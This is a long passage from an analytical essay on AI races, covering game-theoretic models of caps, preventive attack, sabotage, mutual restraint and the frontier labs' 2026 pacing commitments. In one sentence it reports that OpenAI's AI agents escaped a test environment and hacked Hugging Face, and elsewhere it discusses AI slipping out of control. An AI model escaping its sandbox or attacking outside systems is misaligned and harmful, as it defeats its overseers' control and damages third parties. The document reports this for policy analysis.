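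In this model, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, both then take full precautions and there is no risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%. If each knows both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader that can see a close competitor cuts its precautions to stay ahead. The leader's level of safety is then the capability gap between the two teams divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

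Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. They consider two states and give each a level of performance, equal to its capability minus its investment in safety. A state with performance a wins against a rival with performance b with probability

exp(m·a) / (exp(m·a) + exp(m·b))

where m measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20. So even a leader that knew the exact gap could not tell whether it was a slight favourite or almost certain to win unless it also knew m.

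In their model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners to win. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only if the race is highly decisive, which in their main example means that m, the measure of decisiveness, is above about 6. It is always at least as safe for states to know no one's capability, including their own, as for each to know only its own.

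In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was concealing its results and spending heavily. If AI follows the same path, restraint will be easiest while nobody knows how decisive a lead would be.

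To enforce a cap, the parties need to measure each other's power, but in doing so they might learn that they are nearly even. If the talks then failed, they could race harder than before. Because a cap limits each party's share of power, they could reduce this danger by agreeing on the percentages first and measuring afterwards.

A deal between near-equals may not hold. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study a pact with no outside enforcer, in which the laggard stays out of one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the rewards of being first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only when the gap is neither too large nor too small. Forethought calculates that the surplus from a deal is largest at even odds, but it assumes the deal will be enforced.

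Not knowing what rivals are doing can be as harmful as knowing too much about their capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high enough risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they can't monitor each other well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each firm keeps going, hoping the others will quit first.

### Overconfident leaders

Leaders may not feel uncertain. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite research on states' tendency to be too optimistic about winning a conflict. If both sides are too optimistic, their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100%.

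In Forethought's model, the United States and China can still reach a deal when both are very optimistic about winning. If each believes it has an 80% chance, each will insist on at least about 16% of the total resources, which leaves 68% to divide between them. Even at 90% each, their minimum shares add up to only 80%. Agreement becomes impossible only when both put their own chances above about 92%. If the value they place on resources instead grows with the square root of the amount, the limit is about 70%, which two optimistic governments could easily exceed.

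Overconfidence weakens the argument for signing early. Suppose a leader puts its chances of winning at 90% and its rival puts them at 50%. The leader expects events to prove the rival wrong, so it would rather wait until the rival realizes this and will accept worse terms. If the leader is mistaken, it may not find out until it has the weaker position.

Leaders can also overrate their rivals. A leader that does so will find a cap attractive, but it will also race harder if nobody offers one. Before 1961 the United States responded to an imaginary missile gap with a rapid build-up.

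### When an offer reveals a weak lead

A leader might also worry that offering to accept a cap would show that its lead is weak. Suppose the leader knows from an unreleased AI model whether its chance of winning is 60% or 95%, but its rival does not. In Forethought's model, a leader with a 95% chance refuses an even split, and a leader with a 60% chance accepts one. If the leader proposes an even split, the rival can infer that the leader's chance is only 60%. At those odds the leader would settle for as little as 2.5% of the total, so the rival can demand far more than half. A leader that foresees this does not make the offer. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite models in which states hide their capabilities to get better terms, even though the secrecy makes war more likely.

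The rival can't infer from an offer of a cap that the leader is weak if a strong leader would make the same offer. For example, even a leader with a 95% chance of winning would accept a 65% cap, so proposing one reveals little about the leader's chances. A strong leader might also propose an even split because it fears that racing will end in catastrophe.

The worry is also smaller early on, before either side has much private knowledge to reveal. Later, a mediator could ask each side in secret whether it would accept a given cap, and announce an agreement only if both said yes. If the rival said no, it would not learn how the leader had answered.

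## The danger of attack by those left behind

Even a leader that is almost certain to win an AI race could be attacked before it wins. A rival that expects the winner to crush it may launch a preventive attack, using spies, malicious software or missiles to stop the leader from becoming too strong. A growing lead gives rivals more reason to consider such an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that states have started preventive wars because they feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

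### The rival's decision

Suppose a rival has to choose between attacking now and waiting. If it attacks, it fights a war that costs it C. If it waits, the leader becomes dominant with probability q and then abuses its dominance with probability r, which costs the rival L. The rival does better by attacking if

q · r · L > C

This is a simplified version of a model by Patell and Guest, who assume that domination would be worse for the rival than war.

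To illustrate the rule with hypothetical numbers, suppose the rival would lose 20 by going to war and 100 if the leader became dominant and abused its position. If the rival sees a 50% chance that the leader becomes dominant and a 60% chance that it would then abuse its position, the expected loss from waiting is 30, so the rival attacks. If either chance were half as large, the expected loss would be 15 and the rival would wait.

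So a cap can be worth accepting even if it doesn't fully reassure the rival. If the chance of abuse stays at 60%, the rival will wait as long as it puts the chance of dominance below one in three. It could think the leader has a 30% chance of escaping the cap and becoming dominant, and still prefer peace. Patell and Guest make the same argument about promises of restraint. Real governments doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States is on track to achieve it, and that it would use that power to destroy them, so modest reassurance may be enough. The reassurance may not have to last forever either, since a rival that expects to catch up only needs protection until then.

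A cap mainly lowers q, while a promise of good conduct lowers only r. The promise may not be enough if the rival also fears that the leader will lose control of its AI. Suppose the promise convinces the rival that the chance of abuse is only 30%, but the rival sees a further 15% chance that a dominant leader's AI escapes control and does just as much damage. The expected loss is then 22.5, so the rival attacks anyway. As with the leader's own fear of catastrophe, a cap would help most if it came with safety measures.

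When the leader has several rivals, each applies the rule for itself, so the leader has to reassure the most frightened of those that could do it serious harm.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, gives the best-known account of how rivals would respond to a bid for dominance. They expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give one country a monopoly on superintelligence. Sabotage could escalate from covert operations that spoil a model's training to physical attacks on data centres. States that foresee this would not try for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that sabotage is relatively easy and that MAIM already describes the great powers' position.

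If they are right, a leader gives up little by accepting a cap, because its rivals would not let it become dominant anyway. Mutual sabotage is also a kind of cap, but the rivals have not agreed on its level, and they risk war whenever one of them seems to be getting too close to it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a similar arrangement as a possible default for the world, and lists precedents. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's work on nuclear weapons, the United States and Israel launched cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and the United States did the same to North Korea's. These cases show that states sabotage technology they fear. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built a nuclear arsenal despite the sabotage. Between equals, such an arrangement is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and disrupt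 it.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, doubts that either condition holds. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would also not be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold separates tolerable from intolerable progress. Each side would grow more paranoid about the other, and either might attack over a misunderstanding. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could block the attack. If so, a rival planning to strike has a reason to do it early, on even weaker evidence.

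A negotiated cap would deal with part of this problem, because the two sides would have agreed in advance how much power is too much, though they would still have to measure it.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* argues against an American race to superintelligence from the same assumptions that people usually use to support one. These are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this. A nuclear-armed adversary that understood it would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might risk war to stop it. It might also hope to keep the war small by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories. These options make an attack more tempting, because the attacker would have less reason to expect nuclear retaliation.

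Katzke and Futerman argue that advocates of American superiority have given China and Russia good reason to worry. They cite a 2024 essay in which Anthropic's Amodei hoped that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They also cite a war game about a race to powerful AI in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, because players in a game risk nothing by attacking, but it shows that people put in this position see attack as an option.

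Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could race without a serious risk of war only under one of three conditions. The first is that its adversaries do not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry. The second is that the United States hides its progress. The third is that its adversaries think their chance of winning is good enough to keep racing rather than fight. This requires a very close race, which leaves no time for safety. The comfortable lead that is supposed to make an American victory safe would therefore also be the most likely to provoke an attack. A cap could give an adversary an acceptable future even if it is well behind.

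Katzke and Futerman, like Tan, find that fear of losing control of AI might not stop a government from racing. In their example, the government sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the government doesn't, which would be just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would build it. The example leaves out the risk that building it provokes a war. If that war would be equally disastrous, holding back is safer once the chance of war is above about 11%.

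They conclude that the powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did. The conclusion holds only if both sides prefer mutual restraint to winning, and a leader will not prefer restraint if it thinks that war and loss of control are both very unlikely.

### How likely a preventive war is

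Researchers disagree widely about the chance of a preventive war over AI. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and a group at RAND at the low end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the pressures towards such a war. Another version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the framework to three scenarios and finds that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's.

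A leader that reaches AGI first may be more likely to attack a rival that is about to catch up than to be attacked itself. That war would also do the leader great harm, and a cap on both sides would give it less reason to fight. Today's leader might also lose the race to AGI and be the rival that is attacked as it is about to catch up.

Rendall and colleagues see good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI undergoing an intelligence explosion. The possibility that policymakers will dismiss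 superintelligence already looks like a weaker reason for doubt than the other two, given President Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins.

A war could also start in Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. China could then badly damage the American lead without attacking the United States.

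*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether AI would threaten nuclear powers. James Fearon argues that AI would not make a disarming first strike reliable, partly because nobody could test one and the defender could use decoys. Karl Mueller stresses that a false belief could still start a war, for instance if a state wrongly thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. The newsletter Import AI takes the RAND findings to mean that war is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for their advisers, because telling a government how much is at stake might lead it either to negotiate a cap or to plan an attack.

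Some of the disagreement is about facts. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think sabotage works, while Mazarr thinks it would fail without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear a sudden grab for a monopoly, whereas Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would warrant an attack. When he wrote his essay, most reports on Chinese officials' views suggested that the officials saw the competition much as he did.

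*The Manhattan Trap* and the RAND study contradict each other less than they seem to. Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and that governments know it would, because their opponents assume the same. Someone who rejects those assumptions can accept their argument and still think that war is very unlikely. But a leader that is racing because it believes dominance is possible can't be much reassured by a low overall estimate of the risk of war, unless it also thinks that its rivals don't believe dominance is possible.

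A greater risk of attack could justify a tighter cap. Suppose a leader has a 90% chance of winning the race if nobody attacks, a war would be as bad for it as losing, and a cap would remove the risk of war.

| Chance that racing leads to war | Smallest share accepted, linear utility | Smallest share accepted, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 40% |
| 2% | 88% | 34% |
| 10% | 81% | 17% |
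| 30% | 63% | 3% |

If the chance of war is only 2%, fear of attack will not persuade a leader with linear utility to accept a tight cap on its power. A cautious leader already has other reasons to accept one, and even a small risk of war adds noticeably to them.

### Whether reassurance is a needless concession

Critics may object to the United States making any concessions to its adversaries, but Patell and Guest reply that it would make them for its own benefit. A war with a country of similar strength would do the United States severe damage even if it won, so avoiding one may well be worth more than keeping the option of crushing that country later. The United States made a similar choice at times during the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

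Sometimes the critics would be right. If the rival in the earlier example expected losses of 40 from war instead of 20, it would not attack even without a cap, and the leader would not need to accept one to prevent war. But the leader doesn't know its rival's numbers, so it risks either giving up some power to reassure a rival that was never going to attack or ending up in a war because it failed to reassure one that was.

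Extortion is a more serious problem. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States could bind itself, adversaries might be able to force it into unreasonable commitments. A rival that obtained a cap by threatening war could repeat the threat to get a lower one, and it would have a reason to exaggerate its fears. The leader could guard against this by insisting on a cap that also binds the rival, so that the rival would have to accept any tighter limit it demanded.

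### Racing in secret or behind stronger defences

Katzke and Futerman think it would be very difficult for a leader to avoid both the attack and the cap by hiding its progress, because a rival could monitor the leader's electricity use, construction, supply chains and researchers. Even the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Tighter security might put off talented researchers, and it would probably concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single strike could destroy more of it.

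Spying creates a further dilemma for the leader. If rivals can steal its research or models, they can keep up, but if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

What goes on inside a data centre is easier to hide than the data centre itself. But such secrecy may frighten a rival more than reassure it, as the imaginary missile gap showed. Kreps argues that the most dangerous part of the race is the long period before AGI, when states are unsure how far their rivals have got. Secrecy would make that uncertainty worse.

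A more promising alternative is to make an attack less likely to work. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, and to build enough spare capacity to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience, along with ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or to slow it down. A leading company could do some of this itself, by protecting its models from theft and its computers from hackers, but it would depend on its government to stop missiles.

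The leader could also try to deter an attack by threatening to retaliate. Mueller points out that this is hard when an attack is limited or deniable. A government can't easily punish sabotage if it can't prove who was responsible.

Stronger defences can make matters worse if they stop only the milder kinds of attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with ballistic missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. An extension of the earlier example shows why. If an attack succeeds with probability s, the rival gains s · q · r · L from it on average, but also loses something by attacking, whether or not the attack succeeds. Suppose the rival expects to lose 30 by waiting. Covert sabotage works 60% of the time and brings losses of 5, for a net gain of 13. A missile strike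 works 90% of the time and brings losses of 20, for a net gain of 7, so the rival chooses sabotage. If better security cuts the success rate of sabotage to 10%, sabotage leaves the rival worse off than waiting, and its best option is to launch the missiles.

If the leader could also cut the success rate of missiles to 60%, neither attack would be worthwhile. But dispersing and protecting hundreds of sites takes time, and a rival that saw the work might strike before it was finished. Hardening also does not reduce the rival's fear of what the leader will do once dominant. A cap would reduce that fear, and with it the gain from every kind of attack, so the leader would not need near-perfect defences. Mazarr, too, would combine hardening with reassurance, starting with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

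## Accepting limits on condition that rivals do the same

A leader that wants a cap can still be foolish to accept one alone, because a rival could then overtake it. But the fear of being overtaken also gives it a reason to want its rivals capped, so it will tend to offer to limit itself if they do the same. Whether such an offer can work depends largely on what each side would do if it were sure the other would comply.

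### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how a joint slowdown might make AI safer, but whoever holds back alone could be beaten. This is true both in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side wants to race whatever the other does, and in an assurance game (Katzke and Futerman's "trust dilemma"), where each prefers to hold back if the other does too.

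*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models how one game can turn into the other. Two states each choose to pause or to race, and one of them eventually wins whatever they choose. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its AI is safe if it wins. A state that races moves faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. When the winner takes all, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0. A catastrophe is a loss of C for each state.

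Suppose the states are evenly matched and fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time. The model then gives each state these average payoffs:

| What happens | Payoff if C = 0.5 | Payoff if C = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and its rival pauses | 0.63 | 0.39 |
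| It pauses and its rival races | 0.12 | −0.12 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.05 |

When C is 0.5, racing gives a state a higher payoff whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both states end up with 0.35 when they could have had 0.50. When C is 2.5, racing gives a higher payoff only if the rival races too, which makes this an assurance game.

C is how bad a catastrophe is relative to how good a safe win is. Below about 1.6, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would pause. Above about 8.9, it would pause even if its rival raced. Between those values, its choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to pause. At C = 2.5, it should pause if it thinks that chance is at least 61%, and at C = 5, 20% is enough. At C = 0.5, inspectors who merely confirmed that the rival was pausing would not stop a state from racing. That would take penalties for racing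 or a smaller prize for winning.

When one state has a clear lead, its rival is harder to persuade to pause. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states raced or both paused. At C = 2.5, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway and racing would mainly add risk. The rival races, because racing against a pausing leader raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The rival would pause only if C were above about 3.7.

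A cap could persuade the rival by making defeat less bad. If losing safely were worth half as much as winning, the rival would match the leader's pause once C passed about 1.3. For evenly matched states, the same change lowers the threshold from 1.6 to about 0.3, so even the prisoner's dilemma in the table becomes an assurance game. However, this works only if each state believes the winner would leave the loser its share.

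### Restraint over time

In the model, the states choose only once. Real rivals can watch each other and respond, which gives them another reason to hold back.

Suppose two rivals cooperate until one of them cheats, and never cooperate again after that. Let v be what an actor gets in each period of cooperation, w what it gets in each period after a breakdown, and g its one-time gain from cheating. The weight it gives to the next period, compared with this one, is δ, a number between 0 and 1. Cheating costs it v − w in every later period, so cooperation holds if

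g ≤ δ(v − w)/(1 − δ)

With v = 10 and w = 4, the limit on g is 54 if δ is 0.9, but only 6 if δ is 0.5. So parties that look further ahead can keep to an agreement despite much greater temptation to break it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that American governments face a presidential election every four years, which can favour short-term choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

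The formula also applies only if the other side notices cheating after one period. If a cheater can go undetected for four periods and gains g in each, the limit falls from 54 to about 11, with δ still at 0.9.

Small steps reduce what a cheater can gain at any one time. Suppose a cheater could gain 100 if the parties held back all at once, far above the limit of 54. If they instead held back in five steps, a cheater could gain 20 at each step. Even if the benefits of cooperation also arrived a fifth at a time, an actor that cheated at the first step would gain 20 and lose future benefits worth about 48. This works only if the steps are hard to undo, because otherwise an actor could comply four times and then cheat on all five steps at once.

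The parties also learn from watching each other take the early steps. A government that thinks its rival is 40% likely to comply won't pause in the example with C = 2.5, but its estimate may rise above the 61% it needs after it sees the rival keep a few easier promises. It learns much less if it can't see whether the rival kept them.

### Why one breakthrough can ruin cooperation

Repeated cooperation depends on the victim of cheating being able to retaliate. If cheating brings a decisive strategic advantage, no one can punish the cheater afterward.

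Suppose cheating has some chance of making an actor dominant, which would be worth 100 in every later period, and otherwise leads to the usual breakdown, worth 4. Cooperation is still worth 10. Cheating is then the better choice if the chance of dominance is above 6.25%, even with no immediate gain. Patience doesn't make a government less tempted to cheat, because dominance would last as long as the breakdown would.

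The prospect of a breakthrough can weaken an agreement even if the breakthrough wouldn't come from cheating. If each side thinks the race may end before the next period, for whatever reason, it gives less weight to what comes after. An actor with δ at 0.9 that sees a 44% chance of such an ending in each period behaves as if δ were 0.5, and the largest temptation it will resist falls from 54 to 6. Reciprocity therefore works best while a decisive breakthrough still looks distant, and an agreement made then needs something sturdier than reciprocity to sustain it later.

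### Which agreements give a cheater the least

A cheater gains a lead roughly equal to the time its rivals need to notice and respond, multiplied by the difference between its pace and theirs. If rivals need six months to detect cheating and three more to return to full speed, the cheater gains nine months of progress under a complete pause. A Chinese developer that started seven months behind the Americans would end up two months ahead. If the agreement only halved everyone's pace, the same developer would gain four and a half months and still be behind.

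A cap on shares of computing power could give a cheater even less. Suppose the leader secretly runs a sixth more computing power than its cap allows, and its progress rises in proportion. Over the same nine months it gains only a month and a half on its rivals, because they have been working at full speed all along. (A cheater that exceeded its cap by much more would gain more, but it would also have more chips to hide.) But rivals working at full speed may also be taking risks with safety, so this kind of agreement, though the easiest to keep, does the least to prevent a catastrophe.

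An early agreement is safer to sign than a late one because a head start of a few months amounts to more progress once AI speeds up research. This reason is separate from the uncertainty about who will win.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* explains why a pause on training is especially vulnerable to cheating. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, the hardware has many other uses, and whoever continues in secret may gain the lead. Chips and data centres are easier to count than training runs, so a limit on them would be harder to evade. Rivals can also prepare to respond faster to cheating, for instance by keeping their research teams together and their plans ready, though this may look to others like preparation to cheat.

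Another way to reduce the delay is to agree beforehand on what will make everyone stop. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test triggers a pause. A developer then doesn't have to argue for stopping just when it has made a valuable discovery. But it will want to pass the test, so somebody else should probably run the test.

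### Fixed terms and renewal

A leader that would never sign a permanent cap might sign one for five years. With the shorter term, it risks less if it has misjudged its rivals, and it can wait to see how useful AI turns out to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives another reason to expect restraint to be temporary. Each further month of safety research adds less, until a state would gain more by moving first than by waiting.

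If a cap is known to end after five years, neither side can punish cheating in year five by withholding cooperation in year six. If each side expects the other to cheat in year five, it has less reason to comply in year four, and so on back to the start. Governments seldom reason all the way back, but the last stretch of an agreement is still likely to be the weakest. One remedy is to extend the cap by a year every year, so that at least four years always remain. Another is to end the agreement when some condition is met. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would postpone superintelligence until developers have adequate safeguards, which could take decades. The parties then have to agree on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate.

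A more serious objection is that the stronger party can rewrite the terms at renewal. In Forethought's model, a leader with a 90% chance of winning accepts as little as 40% of all resources, so it would sign a 60% cap. If its chance has risen to 99% by the review, it will accept no less than 91%. The rival would still agree, because the alternative is worse, but its 40% share would have lasted only one term.

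The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, even though the United States could have outbuilt the other two. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936. Japan came to resent its lower share, demanded equality, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The limits held for more than a decade, which had some value for all three countries, but they ended because Japan would no longer accept a lower share.

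How much bargaining power shifts before a review depends partly on what the agreement limits. Under a slowdown, the leader may reach the review with a longer lead in time than it had at the start. A cap that works holds the leader at 60% of AI-enabled power instead of letting it reach 90% by then, though the leader could still arrive with better research ideas or a secret plan to break away. Bargaining power also depends on what happens if the two sides can't agree at the review. If the cap lapses unless both renew it, the leader can end it by refusing. If it continues unless both agree to change it, the leader can escape it only by breaking it where other countries can see.

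### The companies' conditional offers

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to say publicly that they would slow down or pause if others did. None offered to cap its own share of AI-enabled power, but these offers are the best evidence so far of how leaders behave when restraint depends on rivals.

On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a mechanism to coordinate a global pause, according to Axios. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says it expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A coordinated pause would require well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check on the others. They would also have to agree on what triggers a pause, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Anthropic adds that one lab could pause alone immediately,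 but this would accomplish much less because it would mostly change which lab was in front.

Anthropic is in effect describing itself as a player in an assurance game. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would have good reason to say the same, because it gains if its rivals hold back. A company's attitude to inspection is better evidence than its stated intentions, since one that planned to cheat would not want outsiders watching its training runs.

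*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement with 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. It says that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting the pace of automated AI research, but they do not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many of them want the option of a pause without wanting the pause itself (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

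OpenAI held back on its own for a time. In July, its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, also cited early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be capable enough at hacking to reach the company's own "critical" threshold. OpenAI launched Astra less than four weeks later. By then, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*.

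*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 12, 2026) proposes three steps, none of which would halt training. Only the first does not depend on anyone else. Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei warns that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

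Altman agreed the same day that the industry should pace frontier AI development, and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI division, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) reported both replies in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, but doubted that companies with so much money at stake would restrain themselves without knowing that their competitors would too. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), Altman acknowledged that pacing would have drawbacks but thought them worth accepting to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

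The evaluators are the most useful part of this for a future cap. A company that lets them in risks fairly little if its rivals do not, and once several companies have done so, each has some way of checking whether the others are keeping a larger promise, such as a cap.

### What the companies have done since

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the wait could grow over time. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its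 next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, scathingly compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Two weeks is indeed very little as a safety measure. The record on Epoch AI's index has changed hands every three or four months, so the wait is about an eighth of the time a company usually leads. Six weeks is a more serious sacrifice, at about two-fifths of that time.

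A small step makes more sense as a first move towards mutual restraint, because Anthropic loses little if nobody copies it. But rivals can't see which model is doing a company's research, so the wait reassures them only if the evaluators can confirm it. Mutual restraint also requires someone to respond. OpenAI has since proposed that all developers show that their safeguards work before they cross agreed capability thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It has not said where the first threshold would be. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

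Anthropic's condition has also become less clear. In June it expected to pause temporarily if others verifiably did. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The two positions are compatible if he thinks the June condition will never be met, but a rival deciding whether to match Anthropic's offer needs to know whether it still stands.

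Meanwhile the companies have kept expanding. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) lists Anthropic's recent commitments to buy computing power, including $35 billion from Lambda, $45 billion from Nscale and more than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years. A company that makes such purchases can still be sincere in calling for restraint, because in an assurance game a company that is unsure of its rivals prepares to race even if it would much rather not. But the purchases make holding back later more expensive, since the company will have to pay for chips that it may not be allowed to use fully.

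### The Chinese criticism

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describes the September statements as an attempt to protect the leaders' position. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the front-runners want to turn a short-term lead into lasting barriers for other firms. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that established companies can afford testing and audits while smaller ones struggle to, so the rules would slow competitors more than leaders. Some Americans agree. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, called the proposal "regulatory capture", and the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic.

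Amodei's first essay partly supports the critics. It says that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to Global Times, the essay also says that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger", and backs continued controls on chip exports to China while asking China to accept similar limits on pace. From Beijing's point of view, accepting those terms would mean remaining in second place. China's Foreign Ministry replied on September 14 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper the governance of AI.

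Even if the criticism is right, the risks may be real, and a leader can be sincerely worried about them and still prefer the remedy that suits it best. But the criticism does identify a weakness of slowdowns. If both sides slow down equally, the rival gets some protection from catastrophe but none from being dominated. In the model, the rival still loses as much by coming second, so it has almost as much reason to cheat. Beijing would find it harder to dismiss an offer that also limited how far ahead the leader could get.

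Some proposals put the burden on the leader. If "the frontier" means the best model in the industry, Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to whoever is in front. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard went further in a June post quoted by Willison (2026), suggesting that the lab with the top-ranked model should not use it for frontier research, while everyone else should have access to it. Howard thinks the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but that seems wrong, because a rival could use the top model to build a better one. The new leader would face the same restriction, so the rule would limit how far ahead any one lab could get. This makes it closer to a cap than to a slowdown, and no leading company has accepted it.

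How much a leader can safely slow down alone depends on the size of its lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the American advantage over China is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. With a lead of about seven months, the United States could lose six weeks and still be ahead. A company whose closest competitor is a few weeks behind would fall behind after the same delay, which may be why the companies keep asking Washington to bind them all at once.

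### Talks between Washington and Beijing

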